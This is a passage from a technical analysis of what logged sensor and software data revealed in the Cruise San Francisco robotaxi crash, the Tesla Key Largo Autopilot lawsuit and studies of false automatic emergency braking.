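In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted copy of Exponent's review alongside a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators.

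Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines scattered through these documents. The main events were:

| Time relative to the robotaxi's impact | Event | Software output or response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −38.3 s | Pedestrian approaches the intersection | Correct label and track |
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | She crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time; vehicle accelerates |
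| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | Predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path |
| −0.78 s | She lands 6.55 m ahead of the robotaxi | Intermittent label and track |
| −0.25 s | | Commands braking and steering because space ahead is occupied |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 8.3 m/s | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | Does not accept this as a stopping place |
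| 1.83 s | It moves off and drags her about 6 m | No track of her or her legs |
| 5.8 s | Its wheels have turned by different amounts | Enters a degraded state and commands a stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest | |

The robotaxi moved off because its software had classified a frontal collision as a side impact. To work out where the vehicle had been hit, the software looked up the pedestrian's tracked position just before impact. She was then so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software placed her at the side of the vehicle. Because a side impact called for a less severe response than a frontal one, the robotaxi tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

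A map error also contributed. The robotaxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule would have let it stay, but the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

The unstable class label was important in the Tempe crash, but it had no effect on the Cruise vehicle's decision to move off, because Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. This rules out the classifier as the cause, though an investigator who saw "unknown object" in the log might have blamed it. The decision depended on the object's position, the side of the impact and the map label. A log of only confidence, class and TTC would have omitted at least two of these values.

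Images would have shown the problem but not its cause. One of the robotaxi's side cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The new UN rules require images only until 7 seconds after the event. If the impact had triggered a recorder built to those rules, its images would have included the start of the dragging but perhaps not the last 1.8 seconds.

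### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided contact if its software had sent a braking command 0.78 s before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane. The software sent the command 0.25 s before impact. Koopman concludes that the robotaxi had time to avoid her and points out that its collision checker had predicted an imminent collision 0.41 s before impact.

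Exponent was more lenient. It argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because people typically need 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. It also wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 s deadline Exponent itself calculated. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the robotaxi did, so a system that took two seconds to respond would still have met the deadline. Based on the logged speeds, the robotaxi was about 23 m from where it later hit her when the Nissan struck her, and steady braking at about 1.3 m/s² from that moment could have stopped it in time.

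The disagreement is over whether the software should have treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down. The log shows that it did not. According to Exponent, the ADS considered whether the Nissan or the pedestrian might cross its own path, but not whether they might collide with each other. Koopman regards this as a design weakness. He also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because California requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Recorded values cannot determine which standard to apply, but without them there would have been little basis for the debate.

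### Who saw the Cruise data

Exponent spent several days at Cruise, where it stepped through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Cruise's own viewing software. It also relied on design documents and employee interviews, and said it had lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the ADS. Like the Tempe investigators, it found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

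The public copy omits the software version and much of the account of how the ADS interpreted the scene, so outside readers can't repeat most of the analysis.

A complete recording also did not ensure that regulators understood what had happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In most of those meetings, staff did not mention the dragging. They played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing the video. Cruise's lawyers could not establish with certainty which video staff had shown the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

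The technical explanation led to a recall. According to NHTSA's summary of its investigation, Cruise filed it on 7 November 2023 because the collision detection software could make a vehicle pull over when it should stay where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The affected software was running on 950 vehicles.

### The Tesla data marked for deletion

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the data still existed. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, not an ADS like the Uber and Cruise systems, and the driver was responsible for watching the road.

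Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car combined its sensor video, EDR data and internal network messages into a single file. Within about three minutes of the crash, it sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. Electrek accuses the company of misleading the police and the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs had a forensic copy made of the Autopilot computer's contents. According to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly examined the copy. Within minutes, he found the key data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

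PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, also relying on the Post, explains that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion, so the deletion was not necessarily aimed at this crash. This routine left Tesla with the only copy that was easy to read. The plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's claim that it had lost the evidence only because the computer had not yet overwritten the files.

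The Spokesman-Review reports that the snapshot showed exactly what the car's cameras had detected, including the woman who died. Gadget Review's *Tesla’s $243M Truth Bomb* goes further, claiming that the sensors detected the parked vehicle and the pedestrians at substantial distances. The article's claim is weaker evidence than a court exhibit, and "substantial" is too vague for calculating a TTC or a required deceleration.

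Even an early detection would not explain why the car failed to stop. The software might have given the object a low confidence score, predicted that the car would miss it, or decided not to brake. The driver's use of the pedals could matter too. An investigator would need the planner's state and the pedal data as well as the camera detections to distinguish between these explanations.

The trial did not have to identify the stage that failed. Fortune (2025) reports that the judge dismissed a claim of defective manufacturing before the trial but allowed other claims and a request for punitive damages to proceed. In August 2025, the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, although the driver admitted that he had been distracted, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). The verdict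 assigned responsibility without making a technical finding about Autopilot's braking decision.

### Braking without cause

Uber told NTSB that hard braking for nonexistent hazards had not increased after it removed the one-second delay meant to prevent false braking. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash.

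False braking is difficult to count from crash records. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The published totals do not show how many of those 25, if any, were caused by needless braking and how many had another cause, such as an inattentive driver hitting a test vehicle that had stopped for a red light.

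Hard braking can also injure the people on board. In 2026, BGR reported on test drivers injured in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis. But an injury does not by itself show that a stop was needless. Suppose the vehicle in the worked record brakes at 8 m/s² for the pedestrian 36 m ahead and stops after 14 m, with 22 m to spare. It had a good reason to brake, but 3.1 m/s² would have been enough. An investigator would look for the cause of the excessive braking in the planner or the brakes. If the pedestrian had not existed, the investigator would look at perception instead.

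In a study of city buses, Gong and Wang tried to use recorded data to distinguish justified from false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Of the 123 classified events, 66 had no valid time-to-collision (TTC) value. A missing value could mean that the road was clear, which would suggest false braking, or that the sensor had lost a real object.

A valid time to collision (TTC) can be misleading too. If a radar mistakes a metal plate in the road for a stopped car, the log will contain a short TTC to that "car", and a check based on TTC will classify the braking as justified because it uses the same measurement that caused the error. An investigator needs camera images or data from another sensor to find the error.

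The driver's response provides some independent evidence of whether the hazard was real. If the driver also brakes or steers away, it probably was, whereas pressing the accelerator suggests that the driver saw no reason to stop. The lack of a response is much weaker evidence of a false activation, because AEB is meant for drivers who have not noticed the danger. Suppose that 40 of 100 activations are for real hazards, and that drivers brake in 20 of those but in only 6 of the 60 false activations. A rule that classifies every activation without driver braking as false would label 74 activations false, including 20 for real hazards.

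The Tempe crash would have been one of the 20. The operator did not brake until 0.7 s after impact. A classifier that relied on her response would therefore have recorded the emergency, detected 1.2 s before impact, as a false alarm.

The four sets of data compare as follows:

| Case | Fields available | What they settled | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Labels, sensors, predicted paths, planned actions, speed and video | With Uber's design rules, why the software mispredicted the pedestrian's path and did not brake hard | Why it never labelled her a pedestrian |
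| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Labels, tracks, predicted paths, side of impact, map data, wheel speeds and video, with much withheld from the public | Why the robotaxi moved off after stopping | Whether it should have slowed when the Nissan hit the pedestrian |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Sensor video, EDR data and internal network messages | That the cameras had detected the woman and that Tesla had received the data | Why the detection did not lead the car to stop |
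| City buses with AEB | Recorded distances and speeds, with a valid TTC for 57 of 123 events | Whether the recorded values met the criteria for a hazard | Whether the detected object was real, and what a missing TTC meant |
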